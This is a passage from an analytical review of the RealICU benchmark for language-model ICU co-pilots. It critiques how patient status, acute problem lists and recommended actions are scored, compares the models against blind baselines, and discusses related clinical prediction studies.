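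The fourth hard case is a window with almost no data. Shen and colleagues print one such window, from the patient with a congenital heart condition. It has four entries and no vital signs. The physicians labelled it stable, which is reasonable given ICU-Evo's summary of the preceding hours, when blood pressure was steady and oxygen saturation stayed between 88% and 94% on an unchanged oxygen flow. A model that receives those hours can conclude that the patient is still stable, but one that receives only the half-hour window should answer "insufficient data" because it has nothing to compare.

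Shen and colleagues define status relative to "recent context" but don't specify how recent. They prompt models for the trend relative to the *provided* context, and the four ways of giving the record provide very different amounts. A patient on day six may be much better than on admission but slightly worse than two hours ago. A model given the full record could fairly answer "improving", while one given only the last few windows could fairly answer "deteriorating". Some of the disagreement between models and physicians may come from this, though nobody has measured how much. A fixed comparison period, such as the previous four hours, would remove the ambiguity.

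### RealICU's results against blind guessing

The table gives the May 2026 results for the three models, all since superseded. The last two rows show results calculated from the published label shares for two programs that never read the record. One always answers "stable", and the other picks labels at random, each as often as it occurs in the reference answers.

| Model | Record given as | Gold accuracy | Gold macro-F1 | Scale accuracy | Scale macro-F1 |
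|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full record | 29.8% | 0.258 | not run | not run |
| | Current window | 31.5% | 0.239 | 40.5% | 0.264 |
| | Retrieved windows | 40.2% | 0.348 | 44.2% | 0.312 |
| | Structured memory | 45.9% | 0.365 | 51.9% | 0.348 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record | 29.4% | 0.233 | not run | not run |
| | Current window | 23.3% | 0.184 | 41.5% | 0.265 |
| | Retrieved windows | 28.8% | 0.256 | 41.1% | 0.269 |
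| | Structured memory | 31.2% | 0.264 | 43.8% | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-235B | Full record | 22.5% | 0.188 | 20.1% | 0.116 |
| | Current window | 15.2% | 0.154 | 17.5% | 0.159 |
| | Retrieved windows | 31.5% | 0.271 | 36.7% | 0.282 |
| | Structured memory | 25.3% | 0.197 | 30.4% | 0.177 |
| None | Always "stable" | 63.0% | 0.258 | 68.8% | 0.272 |
| None | Random, at the labels' frequencies | 46.8% | 0.333 | 53.3% | 0.333 |

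All 22 results have lower accuracy than the program that always answers "stable", most by a wide margin. This alone doesn't show that the models are useless, because a useful warning tool could easily be less accurate than that program if it raised some false alarms.

Eight of the 22 results beat the always-"stable" program on macro-F1. A program that guesses at random, giving each label as often as it occurs in the data, is a stronger baseline. Its precision and recall for each label equal that label's share, so its three F1 scores average one third. Only three results beat that, all from Gemini, and the best is 0.365. On accuracy, Gemini with structured memory (45.9%) is about level with random guessing (46.8%). Shen and colleagues report neither baseline, and without them a reader could mistake 0.365 for modest skill when it is barely distinguishable from random guessing.

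The models may judge patient status better than their accuracy suggests, depending on how Shen and colleagues scored the fourth answer, "insufficient data". They don't explain this or report how often each model chose that answer. If it counts as an error and Gemini gave it for 30% of the windows, an overall accuracy of 45.9% would mean that Gemini was right on 66% of the rest.

The effect on macro-F1 could be larger than it looks. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for computing such scores, averages over every label that appears in either the predictions or the reference answers. A model that answered "insufficient data" even once would then have a fourth F1 score of zero in its average. If this happened here, the reported 0.365 would correspond to 0.487 over the three real labels, clearly better than blind guessing. The always-"stable" program would stay at 0.258 because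 it never gives the fourth answer. The comparison is also uncertain because the baselines here pool all windows, whereas the published scoring procedure loops over stays and does not specify whether the F1 scores are pooled or averaged by patient.

Qwen scored 15.2% with the current window, less than half the 33% expected from picking among three labels with equal probability. This suggests that it often declined to answer or strongly favoured a rare label (always answering "improving" would score 14.6%). A table of each model's answers against the physicians' labels would show which, without new runs.

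How the record is presented to a model affects its accuracy, whatever the scoring rule. On the roughly 150 Gold windows from patients with sepsis or another severe infection, Gemini was right 14.7% of the time with the full record, 32.7% with the current window and 45.3% with structured memory. GPT-5.4 and Qwen also did badly on these windows with the full record, at 15.3% and 10.7%. Giving a model more of the record can evidently make its judgement worse, at least when the record is presented as one long list.

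Shen and colleagues also removed the parts of ICU-Evo's memory one at a time. Gemini's accuracy on Gold fell from 45.9% to 38.3% without the recent raw observations, but by less than a percentage point without the vital-sign trends. The second result is surprising because the task is to judge the direction of change. The memory that they print in full may explain why the drop was so small. Its trend section is empty for the current window and holds only averages and extremes for the whole stay. For heart rate, it gives a mean of 69, a minimum of 58 and a maximum of 85 over 88 hours, which doesn't show whether the rate was rising or falling.

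### Missed declines and false alarms

Even when computed correctly, an F1 score doesn't distinguish missed deteriorations from false alarms. Suppose 22 of 100 windows are deteriorating. One program flags 11 of them and no others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another flags all 22 along with 22 stable windows, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67 for the deteriorating label, although the first misses 11 deteriorations and the second sends a doctor to stable patients 22 times.

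Which program is better depends on how much harm a missed decline does and how many alarms the staff can handle. In a 12-bed unit with a judgement every half hour, there are 576 judgements a day. If 69% of them concern stable patients, as on RealICU-Scale, wrongly flagging one in twenty of those produces about 20 false alarms a day. NEWS2, the simpler warning score that English hospitals calculate from vital signs, also produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. A benchmark should therefore separately report the share of deteriorations missed and the number of false alarms per patient-day, but RealICU reports neither.

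Ay, Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, did count one of the errors separately. They studied 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya who had bled around the brain from a burst artery. Between days 3 and 14, some patients with this kind of bleed lose blood supply to part of the brain. This complication, called delayed cerebral ischaemia, is hard to spot in someone who is sedated. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists each rated every patient's risk of it as low, moderate or high and estimated its probability. They first used data from day 1, then added data from day 3, and then from day 5. A separate panel judged that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, and that 15 cases were unclear.

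A false reassurance was a low-risk rating for a patient who later had the complication. Among the 60 patients, the model gave seven false reassurances on day-1 data, three with day 3 added and two with day 5. One specialist gave between seven and nine at each stage, and the other gave between 10 and 14. On this measure alone, the model appears to judge risk better than the specialists.

The model gave fewer false reassurances than the specialists, but it also rated fewer cases as low risk overall (21.8%, against about 40%), which by itself tends to reduce the number of wrong low ratings. Among patients who never developed the complication, the model gave a low rating 30.5% of the time and the specialists about 53%. That is about 32 more unnecessary warnings per stage among the 141 unaffected patients, in exchange for about six fewer false reassurances. The trade-off may be worthwhile for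 a complication that can destroy brain tissue, but the specialists could have made the same one by lowering their own threshold for a warning.

Ay and colleagues compared raters using the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a rater assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the complication than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.703 to 0.747 over the three stages and the specialists 0.712 to 0.764. The model could give any percentage, whereas the specialists chose among four bands. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the same bands, its AUC on day-1 data fell to 0.666, and they could no longer show that it was within their chosen margin of the specialists' AUC at that stage. SEBES, a score for brain swelling that doctors read off the first scan, reached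 an AUC of 0.716 without a language model.

Signs of the complication in the later data also explain the model's apparent improvement over time. By day 5, 16 of the 60 affected patients already showed evidence of the complication that the model was supposed to predict. Among the 185 patients without such evidence by day 5, its AUC was essentially flat across the three stages (0.706, 0.700 and 0.710). A test that mixes detecting existing deterioration with predicting future deterioration can overstate a model's ability to predict.

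The model's confidence also did not help distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. It averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones, and about a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong.

### Judgements that jump around

Ay and colleagues ran identical data for 20 of the patients three times and got nearly the same answers, with probabilities that differed by 3.9 points on average. This doesn't show how stable the answers would be in a unit, where the data change every few minutes. Staff will soon stop paying attention to a status that swings from "improving" to "deteriorating" and back within the hour when nothing new explains the change.

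CAREBench, a benchmark from October 2025, measures this kind of steadiness. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, had models estimate a patient's risk repeatedly as measurements arrived. For every two estimates made within 10 minutes of each other, they divided the change in risk by the time between them, and then averaged the results:

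$$L_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{(t,t') \in T_c} \frac{|f(x_t) - f(x_{t'})|}{|t - t'|}$$

Here *f* is the risk, between 0 and 1, estimated from the data available at time *t*, and *T<sub>c</sub>* is the set of such pairs. A risk that jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 in six minutes contributes 3 if time is in hours. Lower values mean steadier estimates. Keoliya and colleagues also counted flips, the number of times the risk crossed an alarm threshold of 0.5 in either direction.

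The study compared Qwen3-32B, a language model that was not trained on the patient data, with five smaller programs that were, including decision-tree methods and versions of the old GPT-2 model.

| Event to predict | Qwen's AUC | Best AUC of the others | Qwen's instability | Highest instability of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously high potassium | 0.717 | 0.812 | 10.67 | 0.022 |
| Dangerously low blood sugar | 0.773 | 0.792 | 11.68 | 0.027 |
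| Abnormal vital signs in the emergency department | 0.551 | 0.698 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| Sepsis | 0.615 | 0.694 | 0.138 | 0.049 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.752 | 0.888 | 1.37 | 0.063 |
| Death in hospital | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.304 | 0.032 |

Keoliya and colleagues write that Qwen's instability was an order of magnitude higher than the other models' across tasks. This is true for potassium, blood sugar and ICU transfer, and nearly true for death in hospital. But Qwen's instability was only 1.5 times the next highest for abnormal vital signs and 2.8 times for sepsis. Qwen was the least stable model on all six tasks, though it was also the most accurate on death in hospital.

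Like the program that always answers "stable", a model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 at all times would score perfectly on steadiness, with zero instability and no flips. One of the GPT-2 versions had near-zero instability on five of the six tasks, but its AUC on those five ranged from the best of all the models (low blood sugar) to the worst (death in hospital). The measure also penalises a model for changing its risk estimate sharply when a patient really collapses, as it should. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adjusting for the patient's actual condition. Qwen3-32B is a small model by current standards, so newer models may not show swings of the same size.

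RealICU could support a better version of the test, because Oracle labelled the same patients repeatedly. Researchers could count how often a model's status changes between consecutive checks when Oracle's does not, and measure how long the model takes to follow when Oracle's label does change. Oracle's own mistakes cluster at the borders between stable and the other two labels, so repeated reversals would be much more informative than a single brief disagreement. Shen and colleagues report only that their main scores moved by at most 0.017 when they checked patients every 30 or 60 minutes instead of every two hours. An average can stay that steady even when individual patients' labels switch back and forth.

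### What an alarm can change

A status label doesn't identify a problem or recommend a treatment, so its value depends on what people do when it changes. The best recent evidence on that comes from ordinary wards. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey (*NEJM AI*, July 2026). The program recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. A score above 60 sends a message directly to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on the wards (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

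The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Those are large effects, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the alarm caused them. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the drop came from a change in who the patients were. Other changes in care over the same years could account for more of it. The hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts within the records system, and Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit the whole programme. Pennic concludes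 that the result proves the value of early bedside assessment, which is a stronger claim than this design can support.

A randomized trial described in NEJM Journal Watch gives firmer evidence that a warning can save lives. It covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and tested a program that looks for signs of decline in nurses' charting. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the program and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to the same summary, warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory results have had mixed results. Perhaps nurses' charting contains information that the measurements lack, such as a nurse's decision to check on a patient more often.

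Neither result transfers easily to an ICU co-pilot. The New Jersey alarm works by bringing a critical care team to a patient who didn't have one, and the hospitals switch it off for anyone already receiving ICU-level care. A patient in intensive care already has those staff at the bedside and a monitor that sounds when blood pressure drops. A status label would have to catch what they miss, as with the man whose blood pressure looks fine because his norepinephrine dose keeps rising. The New Jersey group's next step, an alert for patients whose risk is rising fast but has not yet reached 60, is closer to that task.

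## Acute problems: naming what needs treatment now

A doctor who learns that a patient is deteriorating still has to find out why. RealICU's second output is therefore a short free-text list of acute problems, meaning present problems and imminent risks that need active management now. Shen and colleagues' prompt limits the list to problems that are "real and imminent or already developing" and excludes distant or hypothetical ones. The model may return an empty list.

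### Where the boundary lies

Most entries in an ICU record are not acute problems, even when they are medically important. The table sorts some entries from the record of the invented man with septic shock, with a few details added to his history.

| Entry | What it is | Acute problem at hour 14? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, as a billing code | A diagnosis code for the whole stay | Not by itself. The code will still apply on day nine, when he may only be waiting for a ward bed |
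| Type 2 diabetes for 20 years | A chronic condition | Only if his blood sugar is out of control now |
| Haemoglobin of 9.5 g/dL | An abnormal value | No. It is low, but well above 7 g/dL, a common threshold for transfusion |
| Muscle wasting after weeks in bed | A distant risk | No, though it may matter later |
| Urine output down from 50 to 10 ml an hour | A change in a value | Yes, as a sign of acute kidney injury |

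Monitoring software often uses fixed thresholds instead of judgement. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes tools that test whether a measurement stays beyond a chosen limit for a set number of readings, and whether the event is new, ongoing or resolved. Such rules are easy to check, but they can mislead when a patient's normal values are unusual. One RealICU patient with a congenital heart condition has a baseline oxygen saturation of 85% to 93%. An alarm set at 90% would sound for much of the day, though the physicians did not list low oxygen as a problem.

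They did list low blood pressure with reduced cardiac output, although the mean blood pressure had been normal, at 70 to 80 mmHg, in the preceding hours. The patient may have been on norepinephrine, since ICU-Evo's advice for the same window includes adjusting its dose and weaning the patient off it cautiously. Blood pressure that is normal only because of a drug infusion can still be an acute problem.

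The woman with the brain haemorrhage is a harder case. On day eight, the physicians listed three problems: uncontrolled pressure inside the skull that threatened to force brain tissue out of place, worsening high sodium, and ventilator-associated pneumonia. They left out the haemorrhage itself, the reason she is in the ICU, and delayed cerebral ischaemia, which affected nearly three in ten of Ay and colleagues' patients after a similar bleed. A risk that high is hardly distant in the middle of the danger period. Another physician could reasonably have listed it, but a model that did so would get no credit.

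Risks treated before they cause harm are also hard to label. Suppose the invented man's potassium has risen from 5.0 to 6.4 mmol/L by hour 18 because his kidneys are no longer clearing it. High potassium can stop the heart. His doctors give calcium and insulin, the level falls to 5.1 by hour 20, and his heart rhythm never changes. By RealICU's definition, the potassium was an acute problem at hour 18 regardless of what happened next. It arguably still is at hour 20, because insulin moves potassium into the cells for only a few hours and his kidneys haven't recovered. But a reviewer who knows that nothing went wrong may leave it off the lists for both hours. Shen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

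On the project's website, Shen and colleagues define acute problems more loosely, as those "requiring continuous attention and monitoring". Almost everything about an ICU patient needs monitoring, so this definition would produce long lists. But the physicians typically named two problems per window, which suggests they applied the stricter definition.

### Scoring a list

Researchers were scoring machine-written problem lists before RealICU. In ProbSum, a task from 2022 that became a public competition in 2023, programs read hospital notes and wrote the problem list for the patient's daily care plan. *CUED at ProbSum 2023* (Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning system, which combined several versions of Clinical-T5, a medical language model that the team had trained further on 765 notes. The system scored 32.77 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence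 of words that two texts share in the same order. "Renal failure" gets no credit under ROUGE-L when the reference is "acute kidney injury".

*Shimo Lab at "Discharge Me!"* (2024) reports that language models adapted to medicine matched or outperformed medical experts on the competition's data. Those models started from progress notes, in which a doctor had already interpreted the case. RealICU's models don't get such notes, so they have to interpret more of the case themselves.

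RealICU's matcher compares phrases by meaning rather than wording, but Shen and colleagues calibrated it only on phrases describing actions. The window from the patient with the heart condition has two reference problems: low blood pressure with reduced cardiac output, and a risk of fluid overload. The table scores four invented answers for this window. Precision here is the share of listed answers that match a reference problem.

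| Invented answer | Hit@5 | Recall@5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cardiac output | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Low cardiac output; low oxygen; pneumonia; high potassium; delirium | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low cardiac output; fluid overload | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Low cardiac output; fluid overload; low oxygen; pneumonia; high potassium | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a false problem to a model's list doesn't change Hit@5 or Recall@5, and adding a correct one can raise them, so a model has the best chance of a high score if it always lists five. RealICU-Gold has about 2.2 problems per window, so a model that always lists five would average at most 44% precision, assuming that no two answers match the same problem. Shen and colleagues report neither precision nor the average length of the models' lists.

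Padding the problem list takes up a doctor's time. In a 12-bed unit, five problems per patient make 60 entries. GPT-5.4 with structured memory had a Recall@5 of 57.0%, so if it always listed five problems, roughly 15 entries would match the reference lists and 45 would not. Checking those 45 at 20 seconds each would take 15 minutes per round. A false entry can also prompt harmful treatment. For the patient with the heart condition, "low oxygen" might lead a nurse to turn up the oxygen, but the physicians red-flagged raising the saturation above 95%.

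Some of the 45 unmatched entries would be real problems that the physicians left out or worded differently, so precision measured against such short lists would be too low. Physicians could correct for this by sorting a sample of the unmatched entries into real, trivial and wrong.

Windows with no acute problems need a separate scoring rule, because Recall@5 would divide by zero. If the scoring program skips these windows, a model isn't penalized for listing five problems for a patient who is recovering well. If it scores them as zero, a model that correctly returns an empty list gets no credit. Shen and colleagues don't say which they did.

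### Broad and specific answers

Oracle's answer was "haemodynamic instability", a failing circulation, and the physicians' was "ventilator-associated pneumonia", a lung infection that develops after a patient is put on a ventilator. These are different problems, rather than one problem described more or less specifically. The infection can cause the instability, but many patients have one without the other. A doctor responds to instability by supporting the blood pressure and looking for a cause, and to pneumonia by taking a sample from the lungs and starting an antibiotic.

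A broad answer deserves credit to the extent that it would lead to the right treatment. If the patient has ventilator-associated pneumonia, "pneumonia" would lead a doctor to most of the right treatment, though the choice of antibiotic might differ. "Infection" would help less, because the doctor would still have to find the source. "Haemodynamic instability" should earn no credit for the pneumonia, though it could match a separate entry about the circulation.

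Medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT arrange terms in a hierarchy, and a scoring program could use that hierarchy to give partial credit. An exact match might earn 1 point, a term one level broader 0.5 and a term two levels broader 0.25. If the reference list is septic shock and ventilator-associated pneumonia, a model that answers "septic shock" and "pneumonia" would score 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. RealICU's all-or-nothing matching would give it either 50% or 100%.

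But closeness in the hierarchy doesn't guarantee similar treatment. Cardiogenic shock, from a failing heart, and hypovolaemic shock, from loss of fluid, are both types of shock, but a litre of fluid that rescues a patient with hypovolaemic shock can harm one with cardiogenic shock. A hierarchical score should therefore give no credit for a neighbouring term. It should also penalise unsupported detail, such as naming the bacterium before the laboratory has found one. Physicians could instead grade pairs of phrases by whether they call for the same treatment, which would cost more but measure agreement on treatment directly.

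Scores also depend on how the physicians group problems. For the woman with the haemorrhage, they listed raised skull pressure and the threatened displacement of brain tissue as one entry, and high sodium and over-concentrated blood as another. Splitting both entries would turn her three problems into five. The same model answer, naming only the raised pressure and the pneumonia, would then have a Recall@5 of 40% instead of 67%.

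### What the models found

The table gives the May 2026 results for acute problems.

| Model | Record given as | Gold Hit@5 | Gold Recall@5 | Scale Hit@5 | Scale Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full record | 48.6% | 30.8% | not run | not run |
| | Current window | 45.9% | 25.8% | 48.7% | 26.5% |
| | Retrieved windows | 59.6% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 31.5% |
| | Structured memory | 82.3% | 52.6% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
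| GPT-5.4 | Full record | 51.0% | 34.8% | not run | not run |
| | Current window | 50.0% | 29.3% | 47.5% | 26.6% |
| | Retrieved windows | 59.9% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 32.1% |
| | Structured memory | 86.7% | 57.0% | 85.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Full record | 38.4% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| | Current window | 21.3% | 12.6% | 25.4% | 14.2% |
| | Retrieved windows | 37.9% | 21.1% | 37.9% | 20.7% |
| | Structured memory | 60.0% | 36.2% | 64.9% | 37.5% |

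Structured memory raised Hit@5 by more than 20 percentage points over retrieval for all three models on both sets. These gains are the clearest in the benchmark and far larger than those on patient status. Shen and colleagues ran each setup only once, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large and consistent.

Performance looks weaker on Recall@5. If every window had exactly two reference problems, which is close to the typical case, GPT-5.4's scores with structured memory would mean that it found both in about 27% of the Gold windows, one in 59% and neither in 13%. With retrieval, it would have found both in 10%, one in 50% and neither in 40%. So the model is much less likely to miss both problems with structured memory than with retrieval, but it would still miss one in most windows.

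A simpler method, giving Gemini a running summary of the stay along with the current window, achieved three-quarters of ICU-Evo's gain in Hit@5 over the current window alone. With the summary, Gemini's Hit@5 on Gold was 73.2% and its Recall@5 was 45.2%.

Shen and colleagues don't report a blind baseline for this task either. Such a baseline could list the same five problems for every patient, for instance shock, respiratory failure, kidney injury, infection and abnormal electrolytes. In patients this ill, that list might quite often match at least one problem. Comparing its score with the 86.7% would show how much of that result comes from reading the record.

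Structured memory also had the highest Hit@5 in each of the five larger disease groups for all three models. The table compares it with the best other method in each group.

| Disease group | Patients | Gemini, structured memory | Gemini, best other method | GPT-5.4, structured memory | GPT-5.4, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 31 | 82.8% | 59.3% | 85.3% | 58.9% |
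| Sepsis and severe infection | 15 | 81.6% | 57.4% | 86.4% | 60.9% |
| Injury and poisoning | 13 | 81.7% | 63.6% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Lungs | 10 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 92.3% | 67.8% |
| Gut and liver | 8 | 77.9% | 64.5% | 82.7% | 68.2% |

For sepsis, Gemini led the strongest alternative by 24.2 points, according to Shen and colleagues' table. Their text gives 35.8, which is the lead over the current window alone. Gemini and GPT-5.4 had their smallest leads in gut and liver disease, while Qwen had its smallest in heart disease. These differences between groups are less reliable than the overall gain because some groups contain so few patients.

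With the full record, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen each did much worse in sepsis than in any other group. Hit@5 in sepsis fell to 28.7% for Gemini, 31.4% for GPT-5.4 and 23.3% for Qwen. Some of these records may have been too long to process. That would fit with Qwen returning 797 fewer predictions on RealICU-Scale with the full record than with the current window, but Shen and colleagues don't say why those predictions are missing.

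Over long stays, Gemini's Hit@5 with structured memory remained near 80% up to 1,800 hours (75 days). The other methods scored about 20 points lower and varied more. This is encouraging for a tool that has to follow patients for weeks, though the labels for this comparison come from Oracle, and few patients stay that long.

The score may stay steady simply because a patient who has been in intensive care for 50 days often has the same problems today as yesterday. A model could then score well by repeating its old list. Doctors already know about those problems and would benefit most from hearing about new ones. With Oracle's dense labels, evaluators could separately score the first window in which each problem appears and measure how long models keep listing problems that have resolved.

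### Evidence for each problem

RealICU asks models to cite supporting events for each problem, which should let a doctor check it quickly, but none of the benchmark's metrics score those events. A model that names septic shock and cites a normal temperature as evidence gets the same score as one that cites the tripled norepinephrine dose.

Checking that a cited event exists wouldn't be enough, because the event may not support the claim. In its notes on the patient with the heart condition, ICU-Evo recorded a "paradoxical and rapid escalation" in potassium and cited a single reading of 7.3 mEq/L. That level is dangerously high, but a rise can't be inferred from one reading.

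A model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence it cites. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) describes a model that predicts outcomes from hospital records and lists its supporting findings as bullet points. One version was rewarded during training for well-supported evidence, and another was not. By the end of training, the record did not support 44.2% of the rewarded version's bullets and 57.7% of the other's. Yet their balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, was almost the same, at 74.0% for the rewarded version and 73.4% for the other.

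Other benchmarks do score how models use evidence. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which covers obstetrics and gynaecology, a physician selects the key evidence for each decision, and a language model judges how much the tested model's explanation draws on it. The benchmark also tests models on the selected evidence alone. A model that does well on this test but badly with the patient's full record has trouble finding the evidence. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* has agents audit past care and scores both their final answers and how they retrieve and use evidence.

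Bao and colleagues had their three ICU clinicians mark the essential records in each case before seeing which ones the agent had read. RealICU could do the same for a sample of windows. Physicians would mark the entries that establish each problem, and a program would check whether the model cited them.

Researchers are also training models to choose their evidence better. *Incentivizing Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning for Post-Arrival Emergency Care Prediction* (2026) uses decision-tree models to score an agent's choice of evidence and gradually withdraws clinical guidance during training. This is meant to teach the agent which values of a measurement such as heart rate matter and how they affect risk, beyond the fact that the measurement is relevant.

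ICU-REACT, which Miguel Contreras and colleagues published in August 2026, instead teaches models how ICU physicians reason through a decision and links that to retrieval from records in OMOP, a standard format for health data. A sample prompt describes a 75-year-old woman with recurrent high fevers and no clear source of infection. The model must say whether the fevers are a worrying sign and explain which variables are most relevant and why.

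iheallab's *Clin-REACT-31B* reports that the larger trained model scored 44.8% on the framework's own 71 test cases, compared with 40.6% for the model it was built from. iheallab's *Clin-REACT-14B* reports that the smaller one improved from 34.2% to 41.6%, slightly above the larger model's score before this training. Both also improved on three outside benchmarks of clinical reasoning. On a fourth, SCT-Bench, which tests how new information should change a clinical judgement, the smaller model gained 3.3 points but the larger one lost 2.1. That loss matters because a co-pilot has to revise its judgement whenever new data arrive.

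The gains are modest, and the model cards give no confidence intervals. The sample task is also easier than RealICU's in one respect, because the question directs the model to the fever. To list acute problems, a model has to identify the fever among the other entries and determine whether it needs treatment now.

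## Recommended actions: appropriate, timely and complete

RealICU's third output is a list of recommended actions, which are interventions likely to benefit the patient within the next hour.

The one-hour limit is best read as a limit on when the team should act, not on when the patient benefits. An antibiotic, for example, is one of the most urgent drugs in septic shock, yet the patient may take a day or more to improve. RealICU's reference lists mostly cover less than an hour because they start from what the team recorded in one 30-minute window. If the team started a drug 40 minutes later, it is missing from the list unless a physician added it.

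### Four standards for the same advice

The invented man with septic shock is on 0.3 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the dose is still rising. Suppose that a model advises adding vasopressin, while his doctors just raise the norepinephrine again. There are at least four ways to judge the advice:

- *Agreement with the treating team*: it disagrees, because they didn't give vasopressin.
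- *Adherence to guidelines*: it follows them. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes the main international guidelines, suggests adding vasopressin at about this dose instead of raising norepinephrine further.
- *Appropriateness for this patient*: it probably suits him. But vasopressin can reduce blood flow to the gut, so a doctor who suspected that his bowel was dying would hold back.
- *Expected effect on outcome*: uncertain, since large trials have not clearly shown that adding vasopressin saves lives.

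A program can check whether recommendations agree with the record, and simple rules can check compliance with much of a guideline. Judging whether a recommendation is appropriate requires a physician who has read the case, and reliably measuring its effect on outcomes usually requires a trial. Researchers are therefore tempted to measure one of the easier standards and treat the result as evidence for the harder ones.

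RealICU prompts Oracle to combine guideline alignment and suitability for the patient into a single rating. A poor score against these ratings therefore doesn't show whether a model's recommendations departed from the guidelines or didn't suit the patient.

### A study that measured all four

In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied the common choice between high-flow nasal oxygen and noninvasive ventilation for patients who are struggling to breathe. High-flow nasal oxygen delivers warm, fast-flowing oxygen through prongs in the nose, while noninvasive ventilation pushes air in through a tight mask. If either fails, the patient usually needs a breathing tube and a ventilator.

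The study covered 1,261 ICU stays in San Diego between 2016 and 2023. For each stay, a statistical model estimated whether the mask or nasal oxygen was more likely to keep the patient off a ventilator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, then read that estimate, the patient's notes and a summary of the guidelines, and recommended the mask, nasal oxygen or either. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the cases.

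| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the treating team | 462 of 964 definite recommendations (48%) matched the treatment given |
| Adherence to guidelines | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Appropriateness, as judged by physicians | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Outcome when Claude advised the mask | 21% needed a ventilator if they got the mask, 29% if they didn't |
| Outcome when Claude advised nasal oxygen | 24% needed a ventilator if they got it, 53% if they didn't |

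The physicians disagreed with seven recommendations, at least six of which followed the guidelines. Their reasons for disagreeing included right heart failure, vomiting blood and confusion, each of which can make a tight mask dangerous. Lu and colleagues chose not to focus the model on such contraindications because doctors often have to check for them at the bedside. In other cases, either treatment would have been acceptable.

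The physicians also disagreed with each other. Individually, they agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations, so some of the gap between 95% and 65% reflects differences in practice. The sample was small and deliberately included difficult cases. Even a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85% around the 65% figure. The review is good evidence that advice can follow a guideline and still be wrong for the patient, but not of how often this happens.

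How often Claude agreed with the treating team depended heavily on the team's usual practice. The doctors gave nasal oxygen to 73% of patients, so their choice matched Claude's advice 92% of the time when it recommended nasal oxygen and 36% of the time when it recommended the mask. A program that always recommended nasal oxygen would have matched their choices more often than Claude did.

The 53% outcome figure represents only nine of 17 patients. A doctor who chose the mask against Claude's advice may have seen that the patient was tiring, which would raise the risk of needing a ventilator whatever the treatment. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the odds of needing a ventilator were still about a third lower when treatment matched the advice. For nasal oxygen, the confidence interval just included no difference. Lu and colleagues rightly call these results associations.

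### How far RealICU escapes imitation

RealICU's list of recommended actions for a window consists of the recorded actions, apart from routine monitoring, that physicians rated best practice or acceptable, plus any others they thought the team should have taken.

Shen and colleagues present RealICU as a benchmark that goes beyond imitating doctors, so it matters a lot how many actions the physicians added to the recorded ones. The paper doesn't report this number, but we can estimate it from other counts. The physicians rated 2,196 recorded actions and approved 94.81%, or about 2,082. RealICU-Gold has 2,198 action labels. If all the approved actions survived the check for agreement between physicians, 116 labels (5.3%) are additions. If the check removed only recorded actions, there could be as many as 246 additions (11%). However, the totals of 2,196 and 2,198 are suspiciously close, so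 the labels may just be the rated actions, including the harmful ones, with almost no additions.

On the middle estimate, RealICU's action list is the hospital's record with about 5% of entries removed and about 5% added. A program that reproduced everything the team did, including mistakes, would cover about 95% of the list if the number of answers were unlimited.

RealICU-Scale probably follows the recorded care even more closely, because Oracle is prompted to rate each action taken during the window but not to identify actions that the team missed.

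The models' input excludes the actions recorded in the current window but includes what the team did in earlier windows, and a lot of intensive care is repetitive.

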